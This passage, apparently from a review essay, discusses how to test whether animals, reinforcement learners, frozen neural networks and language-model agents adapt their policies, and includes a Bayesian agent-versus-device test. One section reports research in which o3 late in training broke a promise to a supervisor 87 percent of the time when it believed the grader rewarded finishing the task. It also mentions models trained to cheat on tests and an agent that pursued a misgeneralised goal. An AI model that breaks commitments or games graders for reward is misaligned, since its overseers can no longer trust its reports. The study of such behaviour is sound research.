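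One bird, Chick No. 3, failed on only six of its last 60 trials. It moved sideways with its head up, apparently watching a piece of glitter tape on the wall above the cup, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was directly in front of it. If it lowered its head too soon or too late, it chased the cup away like the other chicks. It had adapted its way of getting food without changing how it walked towards something it was looking at.

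### Frogs with rotated eyes

More time seems not to have helped the frogs in the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's experiments. A memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes how he cut amphibians' optic nerves and rotated their eyes by 180 degrees. He wanted to know whether the animals would see normally once the nerves grew back, or would permanently see the world upside down and reversed from right to left.

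In a 1957 article, Sperry reported that the distortions persisted. In a related operation, he connected each eye to the wrong side of the brain. When a fly moved on the frog's left, the frog struck at the corresponding point on its right, and it kept making this mistake indefinitely, with "no evidence of correction by re-education". Other researchers rotated the eyes of embryos before the eyes began to work, and these animals also grew up with inverted vision. Sperry concluded that the connections that guide a frog's strikes form during growth, ultimately under genetic control, rather than through experience.

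The frog got no food from striking because it always missed, but its aim did not change. By the adaptation criterion, aiming is not a policy that the individual frog adapts, although evolution may have adapted it over many generations. The rotation experiment tested only the frog's aim, and the same frog might learn to stop striking at something that tasted bad.

Hershberger points out a weakness in such experiments: the surgeon alters the animal instead of its environment. If we describe the frog's policy as a rule from the image on its retina to a strike, rotating the eye changes only what each strike achieves. But if we describe it as a rule from the fly's position to a strike, rotating the eye changes the policy itself. Hershberger avoided this ambiguity by moving the food cup.

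### The difficulty of producing habits in people

If practice makes rats inflexible, it might do the same to people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to show this. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist on that side. One group had two practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. A student acting out of habit would keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

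The students with more practice were no more likely to do this. Longer training also didn't produce stronger habits in the other four experiments, two of which were attempts to repeat the only earlier study to find the effect in people. That study had 31 participants, some of whom trained for three days. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to find the effect using the other standard manipulation, in a version where responding prevented the reward.

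Thirty-three trials is little practice compared with the hundreds of rewards that rats receive, but this difference explains less about the studies that trained people for days. People may also adapt because they can learn of a change from a sentence, as the students did. The results suggest that repetition alone doesn't easily stop people from adapting in these tasks.

Experimenters can also make the opposite mistake and take a goal-directed action for a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, show that this can happen when experimenters devalue an outcome too weakly. For example, someone who still quite likes a snack has a reason to keep working for it. Weak goal-directed control and unusually strong habits can lead to failures to adjust that look the same, and de Wit and colleagues note that weak control may be the cause in compulsive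 patients.

### From adaptation to belief and desire

Some psychologists conclude from these tests not only that an animal adapts, but that it acts on beliefs and desires. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson defend their 1990 argument that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the animal acts because it believes the action causes some outcome and desires that outcome. Experimenters test for the belief by changing the contingency between action and outcome, and for the desire by devaluing the outcome.

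The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment tests such a hypothesis in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing, perhaps the experimenter failed to change its desires. Heyes and Dickinson agree that this can happen. For example, making a rat thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard it works for sugar water only if it has previously drunk some while thirsty. But they think researchers must at some point accept a negative result, because otherwise nothing would stop people from attributing beliefs to sunflowers that turn towards the light.

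Allen and Bekoff also defended the chicks, arguing that Hershberger's birds reached the cup on roughly 30 percent of trials, which might be often enough to sustain a belief that approaching food gets it. Heyes and Dickinson reply with an experiment on a pigeon. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged that any peck would cancel the food. The pigeon kept pecking and got nothing, so the signal no longer predicted food and the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

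The pigeon resumed pecking after being fed for *not* pecking. If occasional success had sustained a belief that pecking brings food, it should have resumed after pecks that were followed by food. This is good evidence against that explanation for the pigeon but weaker evidence for the chicks. Some chicks also improved and then got worse, but Hershberger attributes this to a conflict between approaching the cup and approaching the glitter tape.

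Like the mouse that turns towards the cheese even on the conveyor belt, the pigeon might seem to adapt by the one-sentence definition but would fail the formal test. Its pecking fell after pecks began to cancel the food, but only because the signal no longer predicted food. The pecking would have fallen in the same way if pecks had had no effect.

Heyes and Dickinson justify such experiments in general much as Kenton and colleagues do. Evolution makes unthinking behaviour look rational in an animal's natural surroundings, so experimenters have to break the usual relation between action and outcome. However, their conclusion requires more than the criterion does. The homeostat adapts without anything we would ordinarily call a belief, and a rat that stops pressing only after repeated bad experiences may not need a belief either.

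The philosopher Susan Hurley takes a middle position in *Making sense of animals*, arguing that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons that they can't use outside a particular context. On this view, a rat whose pressing is goal-directed in one box and habitual in another could have a reason for pressing in the first, even though it fails the test in the second.

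The psychologist Mimi Liljeholm objects to explaining agency as goal-directed behaviour, because theories of such behaviour conflate contingency with reward. Someone may have full control over which of two songs a radio plays and not care which one plays. Liljeholm proposes measuring agency by instrumental divergence, roughly how much the available actions differ in their outcomes. This measures control over events, whereas the adaptation criterion tests whether a system's goals shape its policy.

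### Artificial learners

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) asks similar questions about computer programs in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. He compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples of correct answers. Both kinds of program satisfy the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Butlin nevertheless argues that only the reinforcement learners are agents. Their training is sensitive to the effects of their outputs, so they learn to exploit how one output affects later inputs. A program learning to label photographs, by contrast, normally has no influence over which photograph comes next.

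In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Butlin adds a distinction among reinforcement learners that resembles the one between habits and goal-directed actions. All reinforcement learners plausibly have a minimal form of agency, but those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

Suppose two programs press a lever for pellets worth 10 points each, and the experimenter then changes the value to −5. The first program stores only a score for pressing. The score starts at 10, and after each press the program moves it a tenth of the way towards the points it has just received. The score falls below zero after 11 presses, and the program stops. The second program stores separately that pressing produces a pellet and what a pellet is worth, so once it learns the new value, it can stop without pressing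 again. Both programs adapt, but only the second would pass the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats.

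## Neural networks frozen after training

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually stop adjusting them before putting the network to use, which leaves it frozen. Kenton and colleagues treat frozen networks much as they treat the thermostat. They count reinforcement learning together with its training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They write that the learnt policy by itself, "in general, won't be an agent", because it would change only if someone retrained it.

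Suppose engineers train a simulated robot in a corridor of five squares, with a charger in the fifth. At each step, a small network receives the number of the robot's square and outputs "left" or "right", and training rewards it for reaching the charger quickly. The trained network outputs "right" in every square, and the engineers freeze it. Then one of them swaps the controls, so that "right" moves the robot left. The robot goes from square 3 to square 2 and then to square 1, where it pushes against the wall indefinitely. The square numbers in the network's input are evidence that something is wrong, but the network only maps each number to a move and cannot change the mapping.

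If the engineers switch training back on, the robot will sooner or later try "left", reach the charger and collect the reward, and the network will eventually output "left" everywhere. If they instead disconnect the controls so that neither output moves the robot, the reward will not favor either output. The network and its training together therefore respond to the change because of what the outputs achieve, as the formal test requires.

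### Competence without adaptation

Before the controls are swapped, the frozen robot appears to have a goal. Someone can place it in any square or push it back along the way, and it still reaches the charger. One fixed rule handles all these object-level interventions. Larger frozen networks can handle far more. A Go program can respond to positions nobody has ever played and win, without any change to its weights. If a frozen network of comparable skill were looking for weaknesses in a bank's software, its inability to cope with swapped controls would not make it any less dangerous to the bank. A system can therefore pursue a goal competently, and do harm, without being an agent by this criterion.

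Kenton and colleagues can answer that the network's goal-directedness came from training, as the thermostat's came from its designers. Training kept the network's rule because of what the rule achieved, so the rule will probably achieve the same thing in conditions like those of training. Anyone worried about harm should therefore test the network together with its training, and should not be reassured if the network alone doesn't count as an agent.

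This answer works only if the network pursues the goal that training rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a well-known exception, a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of to get the coin. If the coin had been elsewhere during training, the program would have learned a different route, so the coin counts as the utility under a test that includes training. But the frozen program runs to the right even when the coin is somewhere else, so someone who assumed it was pursuing the coin would predict its behaviour wrongly.

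*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as systems become more capable, success at a task becomes weaker evidence that they have the right goal, because behaving helpfully may also serve a different goal.

### How a network with fixed weights can learn

Suppose the engineers build another robot, whose network also takes in its last command and the square it was in before. During training they swap the controls at random between trips, so the network learns to reverse its commands if the last one didn't move the robot toward the charger. They then freeze the network and swap the controls. From square 3 the robot puts out "right" and moves to square 2. It then puts out "left" until it reaches the charger, although none of the network's weights have changed.

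A language model can do something similar on a much larger scale, because its input is the whole conversation so far, including the results of anything it has already tried. Researchers once had to train networks specially to learn this way, an approach they called meta-learning. A chatbot now does it whenever a user corrects it and it follows the correction for the rest of the conversation.

Whether the robot with a memory has adapted depends, as with the woman in the shower, on what "policy" means. If its policy is the whole map from history to action, the policy did not change after the swap, and the robot was only responding to a new input. If its policy is what it currently does in a given square, the policy has changed.

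For people, Kenton and colleagues need "policy" to mean the current way of acting, because otherwise nobody would ever adapt and nothing would count as an agent. The word should mean the same for a network. They deny that a learnt policy is an agent because it is frozen after training, but frozen weights fix the current way of acting only in networks that, like the first robot's, carry nothing over from one moment to the next. Their qualification "in general" allows for exceptions, which include the many networks now in use that do carry something over.

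An experimenter still has to decide what counts as one run. If she gives a language model twenty tasks in one conversation and changes the rules after the tenth, she may see it adapt. If she opens a new conversation for each task, the model starts afresh every time and makes the same first attempt twenty times. Both experiments are sound, but the first tests the network together with its growing record of the conversation, while the second tests the network alone. Unlike the woman in the shower, who will remember the reversed handle next week, the first system loses its adaptation when the conversation ends, unless someone saves the record.

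### Language-model agents when the rules change

Experiments on language-model agents, which act by running commands or calling other programs as tools, give mixed results on how well they adapt in this way. The easiest case is a change that the tool itself reports. In sample transcripts from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model calls a mapping tool to get the distance between two points, with the "mode" setting at 2. The tool returns a message that the mode has changed and must now be 3. A model trained by reinforcement learning repeats the call with 3. A model trained to imitate examples ignores the message and continues from its own assumptions. Two transcripts can't show how common either response is, but they do show that a model can fail to adapt even when it has been given the information it needs.

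Changes that nobody reports are harder for agents to notice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of how models repair software after the programs it relies on change, describes an experiment by Kraishan, who planted different kinds of fault in agents' tools. The agents pointed out plausible but wrong values far less often than explicit errors. If an experimenter changes a tool's effects silently, the agent may therefore fail to adapt because it never noticed the change.

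Psychologists' reversal tasks don't include error messages. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model tuned on records of human choices in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two slot machines. For 50 rounds the first machine paid 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and then the odds swapped. On average Centaur shifted only weakly away from the first machine, and in some repetitions it didn't shift at all, although its training data had included a similar task with several reversals. Centaur thus adapted poorly to a simple change in the consequences of its actions. But it was trained to imitate people, not to win money, so the result may not carry over to models trained to complete tasks.

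*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a more demanding reversal task. The model receives one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5 and a wrong one earns nothing. After every 15 to 32 trials, without warning, the correct answers to all four words swap. A model that learns each word separately has to fail once on each of them after every swap, whereas one that has learned that the answers swap together can infer the other three changes from a single failure. The experimenter can therefore distinguish a Skinnerian learner, which needs to experience each new consequence, from one that infers some of them beforehand.

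Noticing a change is also different from adapting to it, as the riders of the reversed bicycle found. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests only whether a model notices. The model explores an environment, someone changes one of the environment's rules, and the model has to report the change and then identify when it happened. A model could do this perfectly and still act as it did before.

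*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests whether agents that work through a computer's command line act on a change in their environment. The experimenters take a task that an agent has completed, find an assumption that its solution relied on, and change the environment so that the assumption no longer holds, while keeping the objective the same. They measure adaptation by how much performance drops from the original task to the altered one. Observing the change did not by itself determine whether agents recovered. The experiment is close to the adaptation criterion, but it scores the agent's success, whereas the criterion requires only that the policy change because of the new consequences. An agent that responds to those consequences by trying three new approaches meets the criterion even if all three fail.

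Language models can also change their behaviour when no consequence has changed. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites work showing that small edits to a tool's description can greatly change how often a model prefers that tool. The tool still does the same thing, so the model resembles the pigeon that pecked at a signal regardless of what pecking achieved. An experimenter who uses a prompt to announce that an action's effects have changed also changes the prompt's wording, so she needs a control in which the wording changes and the effects don't. In the paper's own experiments, the tools' effects stay the same but the required form of the request changes. An agent that learns the new form has adapted to a changed consequence if its action is the text it writes, since the old text no longer works, but not if its action is the use of the tool, whose effects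 haven't changed.

### Measuring effort towards a given goal

A language model can also fail at a task because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares three averages, namely the model's actual result, the result of acting at random, and the result that the model would get by using its abilities fully:

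goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with an error of about 10 percent each time. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. With four blocks to choose from, perfect choices would average 17. Suppose a model's measuring skill should bring it to 16.8, but it averages 15.9. It has then gained 0.9 centimetres over random choice when it should have gained 1.8, so its score is 0.5. The researchers tested measuring skill in a separate task, where the model only had to estimate the height of one block.

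They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model.

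A system can do well on this score without meeting the adaptation criterion. The first robot scores 1 in its original corridor because it always takes the shortest route to the charger, which no policy could improve on, but it can't adapt to anything. Everitt and colleagues measure effort in a world that stays the same, though they also tried telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first message improved its towers somewhat and the second made them worse. This drop isn't clear evidence of adaptation. The second message is close to a statement that the model's actions have no effects, and an agent that believed it would have reason to stop trying, but a model might also do worse because it was trained on a lot of text by discouraged people.

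All these results concern the goal given in the prompt. A model may also have learned other goals in training, such as keeping its answers short, which Everitt and colleagues note could conflict with measuring blocks carefully. The models they tested are also well behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence about agents in use today.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can look for goals that nobody wrote into the prompt by observing what a system adapts to. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a language model that adjusts its answers to the user's political views. Its goal may be to please the user or to get more reward. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as pleasing users earns reward.

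Højmark and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to separate such goals. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends causally on what it believes the grader prefers. They measure this by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes with it.

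The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that mention the grader's preferences as fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not work well, because the statements are false and often implausible, and a capable model may recognise a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

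The first attempts changed beliefs about one party at a time and failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. In the final design, two parties always have opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses A more often than the second, the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The gap is the difference between the two copies' rates of using A, in percentage points.

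The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader, perhaps because its training had been the least effective.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run that included no safety training. In the honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. Early in training, the first copy broke its promise 40 percent of the time and the second 24 percent.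 Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The researchers also compared two open models with versions of them that had learned to cheat on programming tests, using a harmless choice between two ways of writing a list in Python.

| Model | Behaviour | Gap in favour of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in training | breaking a promise | 16 points |
| o3, late in training | breaking a promise | 78 points |
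| gpt-oss-120b | coding style | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | coding style | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | coding style | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | coding style | 15 points |

The coding-style results count against the explanation that later versions of o3 are simply more suggestible. Over the same run, the gap rose markedly only in pairs that included the grader. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

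The design closely resembles the devaluation test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats. The models first learn what the grader prefers, then have to apply that knowledge to tasks where doing so earns no reward. In both cases the behaviour changes before the subject experiences any new consequence. The experiment also fits Ryan Carey's point that only representations of an action's influence can affect a policy, because the researchers change the representation, not the grader.

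It is not the full formal test. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for itself or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Testing the first condition for a terminal edge would separate the two. An experimenter would have to convince a model that the grader's scores no longer have any effects, then see whether it still does what the grader prefers.

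Another difficulty with using this method to test frozen networks is that fine-tuning on documents changes the weights, so the researchers measure a new model and draw conclusions about the old one. They assume that fine-tuning changed only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the two models broadly on unrelated tasks. They also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results, so if a model fails to respond, the fine-tuning may simply have failed to instill the belief. The rise over training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Even so, the large gap late in that run is good evidence that the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

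### What adapting without retraining requires

A frozen network that copes with changed rules must get its new behaviour from something it already contains. By a theorem of Richens and Everitt, a network that does well across a large enough range of changes must contain an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. They compare such a system to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who can't experiment there by making random decisions. To decide well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

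Correlations alone are not enough to predict the effects of a change, however much data a system has. Suppose half the people in a town have an infection, and 90 percent of the infected but only 10 percent of the others have a fever. A network trained on their records learns that someone without a fever has a 10 percent chance of being infected. Then everyone takes a tablet that removes fevers. If infection causes fever, people without a fever now have a 50 percent chance of being infected, because the tablet removed the symptom but not the infection. If fever caused infection, the chance would still be 10 percent. The records are the same in both cases, so a network that gives the right answer after the change must have learned the direction of causation from something other than the records.

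Conversely, someone with an accurate causal model can work out the best policy for any change of this kind, and a slightly inaccurate model gives a policy with slightly higher regret. The result covers "almost all" environments because there are contrived exceptions. For example, if a variable affects how much a payoff varies but never its average, an agent that maximises the average has no reason to react to the variable, so its policy contains no information about that variable.

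*General agents contain world models* changes the goal instead of the environment. The agent's actions always have the same effects, but each time it receives a new goal, which may consist of many steps in a given order. To extract the agent's knowledge, a questioner offers it a choice between two incompatible goals, such as making a certain move succeed at most 30 times in 100 tries or making it succeed more often. The agent starts on whichever goal it has the better chance of achieving. By varying the number 30 and watching where the choice switches, the questioner can estimate how likely the move is to succeed.

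If an action really leads to a certain state with probability *P*, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Here *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle, and *δ* is its failure rate compared with a perfect agent. If *P* is 0.5 and the agent achieves 101-step goals half as often as a perfect agent would, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. An agent that often fails at long tasks must therefore still have learned a good deal about its environment, but an agent that is perfect only at single-action goals need not have learned any of these probabilities.

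Richens and his co-authors tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

In terms of the animal experiments, the 2024 theorem concerns contingency and the 2025 theorem concerns the value of outcomes, including when actions work by changing the environment, as the mouse's did. Together, the two results show that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent that pursues new goals needs to predict what follows from its actions, but it need not know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It would need to know this once the environment changed, as when somebody hands out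 tablets in the town with the infection.

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. The theorems show that someone could extract a world model from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. A frozen network that copes with many changes or many long goals must therefore have learned how its actions affect the world before it was frozen, and it keeps that knowledge even though it no longer learns.

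### A recommender trained on past clicks

An analysis that leaves out training can go wrong. The recommender that aims for predicted clicks is an example. *Agent Incentives* used a diagram in which the user's changed opinions don't affect the prediction, and judged the recommender safe, but Kenton and colleagues showed that this judgment depends on where the user model came from.

Suppose engineers fitted the user model to last year's records. Users who saw a calm post clicked on 30 items in the following week, and users who saw an angry post clicked on 40, because the angry post changed their opinions in a way that made them click more. The model has no variable for changed opinions, but it predicts 40 clicks for the angry post, so the recommender learns to show angry posts. If angry posts had not changed users' opinions last year, users who saw one might have clicked on only 20 items. The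 model would then have predicted 20, and the recommender would have learned to show calm posts.

The recommender's policy thus depends on how posts influence people: this year's users see angry posts because such posts changed the opinions of last year's users. But this dependence arises entirely during training, so testing the frozen recommender would not reveal it. If people stopped reacting to angry posts tomorrow, the recommender would go on showing them, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that its policy does not depend on the posts' influence. Someone relying on the diagram would make the same mistake.

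A different user model could make the original analysis correct. It would have to predict what people would click on if their opinions didn't change. In this example, that is 20 clicks for the angry post. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later described a procedure of this kind. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of these researchers, gives optimising engagement without manipulating the user as an example use of that work.

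Companies can also refit such models regularly. If they refit a recommender every month, each month's records contain the effects of the previous month's posts, and the next version learns from them. Each version is frozen while in use, but the series of versions adapts to how people respond.

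## The Bayesian test of agent versus device

An outsider studying a company's recommender usually can't retrain it or change how its users react to posts, and at best has a record of what the system observed and did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) designed a test for such records in *Agents and Devices*. The test compares two kinds of description. A device description states directly what the system does with each input, for example "keep going until there is a wall ahead, then turn". An agent description states a goal, such as reaching a red balloon, and derives the behaviour from it. The observer works out how well each kind of description predicts the record, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

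The test is a formal version of Dennett's intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues introduce it with three of his examples. Physics directly predicts the parabola of a falling stone, whereas a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain it. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat the room when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use a network from the Go program AlphaGo. A direct description of the network would be an enormous list of weights, whereas its goal is simply to win at Go. It is therefore much simpler to describe as an agent, although it only reacts to the position on the board and doesn't search ahead.

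### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The observer doesn't know in advance which rule a device would follow or which goal an agent would have. Orseau and colleagues therefore average over many of each, and call each weighted average a mixture:

P(actions | device) = sum over rules *d* of *w*(*d*) × P(actions | *d*)

P(actions | agent) = sum over goals *u* of *w*(*u*) × P(actions | *u*)

Each weight *w* is the prior probability of that rule or goal, and the weights in each mixture add up to 1. All the probabilities take the system's inputs as given. The observer starts with equal probabilities for device and agent, so Bayes' rule gives

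P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

The averaging penalises a class of descriptions that could have fitted almost anything. Suppose that one of a thousand equally weighted rules predicts the record with certainty and the others rule it out. The device mixture then gives the record a probability of 1/1000. If one of four equally weighted goals likewise predicts the record with certainty and the others rule it out, the agent mixture gives it a probability of 1/4, and the odds favour an agent by 250 to 1.

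### The formulas for a small maze

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a simulated triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a maze containing four coloured balloons. A device in this world reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. This makes 24 possible situations, and there are 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 280 trillion, rules that assign one move to each.

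Devices may also behave somewhat irregularly. In each situation, the observer treats every possible set of probabilities for the four moves as equally likely beforehand. If a situation has occurred *n* times, averaging over these sets gives

3! × (*n*<sub>up</sub>! × *n*<sub>down</sub>! × *n*<sub>left</sub>! × *n*<sub>right</sub>!) / (*n* + 3)!

where *n*<sub>up</sub> is the number of times the triangle went up, and so on. Multiplying these factors for all the situations gives the probability of the whole record under the device mixture. A triangle that has faced one situation six times and always moved the same way gets a factor of 1/84. Guessing each move at random would give 1/4096. The formula thus rewards regular behaviour, but the observer has to learn each situation's regularity separately.

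For agents, the observer first works out which moves are best from each square for reaching each balloon. An agent takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − *ε* and makes a mistake with probability *ε*. Because the observer doesn't know the error rate *ε*, the formula averages over all values from 0 to 1:

P(actions | *u*) = (product of 1/*b* over best moves) × (product of 1/(4 − *b*) over mistakes) × 1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*)]

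Here *b* is the number of best moves at each step, *T* is the number of steps, *k* is the number of steps on which the triangle took a best move, and C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* steps out of *T*. The first product reflects the agent's indifference between equally good moves, and the second spreads its mistakes evenly over the remaining moves. The last factor is a penalty for not knowing the error rate.

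Suppose there is always exactly one best move. A triangle that takes it 20 times in a row gets a probability of 1/21. A single mistake lowers this to 1/1260, still far higher than the roughly one in a trillion for random guessing. The agent mixture averages this result over the four balloons, so having to identify the right balloon lowers the probability by at most a factor of four.

### Results in the maze

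Orseau and colleagues report each result as a negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed. Lower scores are better. The odds in the table are calculated from the differences between scores, and a difference of 2.3 corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 290 million to 1 |
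| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 12 to 1 |
| Changing balloons midway, agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, agents may not switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, 1 trillion to 1 |

The scores also measure compression, since a more probable record has a shorter code. Writing down 25 moves with four options each takes 50 bits. The device mixture shortens the circling path to about 26 bits, whereas the agent mixture lengthens it to about 54 because no balloon would explain moving in circles.

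The odds in favour of an agent are higher for the triangle that wandered for 66 steps before reaching its balloon than for the triangle that went straight there. The longer record contains more evidence, and this balloon was hard to reach by accident. The test therefore doesn't require competence, and the odds don't measure how competent an agent is.

The test gave the random path a 92 percent probability of being a device, although neither mixture explained it well. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.63, better than either mixture. The test assumes that every system is either an agent or a device, so the probability shows only which description fit less badly.

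### Changing the class of agents

In the last two rows of the table, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, much of this path consists of mistakes, whichever balloon the observer takes to be the goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture in which an agent changes its goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). This makes little difference for an agent that never changes its goal, since it lowers the log-probability of its path by at most ln(*t* + 1) after *t* steps, or about 4.6 after 100 steps.

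Allowing the goal to change reverses the verdict, although the triangle's path is the same. This is reasonable because people do change their minds, but an observer who allowed a new goal at every step could explain almost any path, so the formula must assign a low probability to changes. The probability of agency thus depends on what the observer believes agents are like, as Orseau and colleagues intend. They call this probability subjective and their definition of agency relative.

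The choice of goals can also produce a bad result. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a place where there is none. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random can't be distinguished from looking for cheese. They use the example against the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but acknowledge that the measure gives a score of zero for any goal the system can't affect.

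The definition of the Bayesian test doesn't exclude such goals. Suppose an observer adds a fifth balloon that the triangle can't reach. Every move is then equally good for reaching it, so this goal gives each move a probability of 1/4. On the random path, the goal would score 138.63, plus about 1.6 for being one of five goals. The total of 140.2 is lower than the device's 141.64, so the test would favor calling the random triangle an agent by odds of about 4 to 1.

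### Choosing rules and goals in general

An observer of an unfamiliar system has no short list of possible devices to consider. In principle, Orseau and colleagues would include every rule that a computer program can express, and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so that shorter programs count for more. But one of these programs is a planner that works out the best actions for any goal, so every agent can also be described as a device that combines the planner with the agent's goal. The odds in favour of an agent therefore can't exceed a limit set by the length of the planner, however long the observer watches.

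They also consider a prior that penalises programs for running time as well as length. Planning takes a lot of computation, so this prior gives little weight to device programs that plan. But it doesn't penalise the agent mixture for planning, so the test may now classify everything as an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving goals a lower weight, for example 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup> instead of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. They don't derive the factor of 2 in the exponent, and a different factor would give different odds.

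McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment. One can always suppose that the system believes any other behaviour would make success impossible. Optimality for *some* goal therefore can't distinguish agents from other deterministic systems, which McGregor and colleagues name as a challenge for the Bayesian approach. The test therefore has to specify which goals count, and in the maze it avoids the problem by allowing only four.

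*Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions two general ways of avoiding such trivial goals. The observer can penalise complicated goals, as the weights based on program length do, or consider only goals that concern something other than the system's own actions. The second method allows "reach the red balloon" as a goal but excludes "move left, left and then up".

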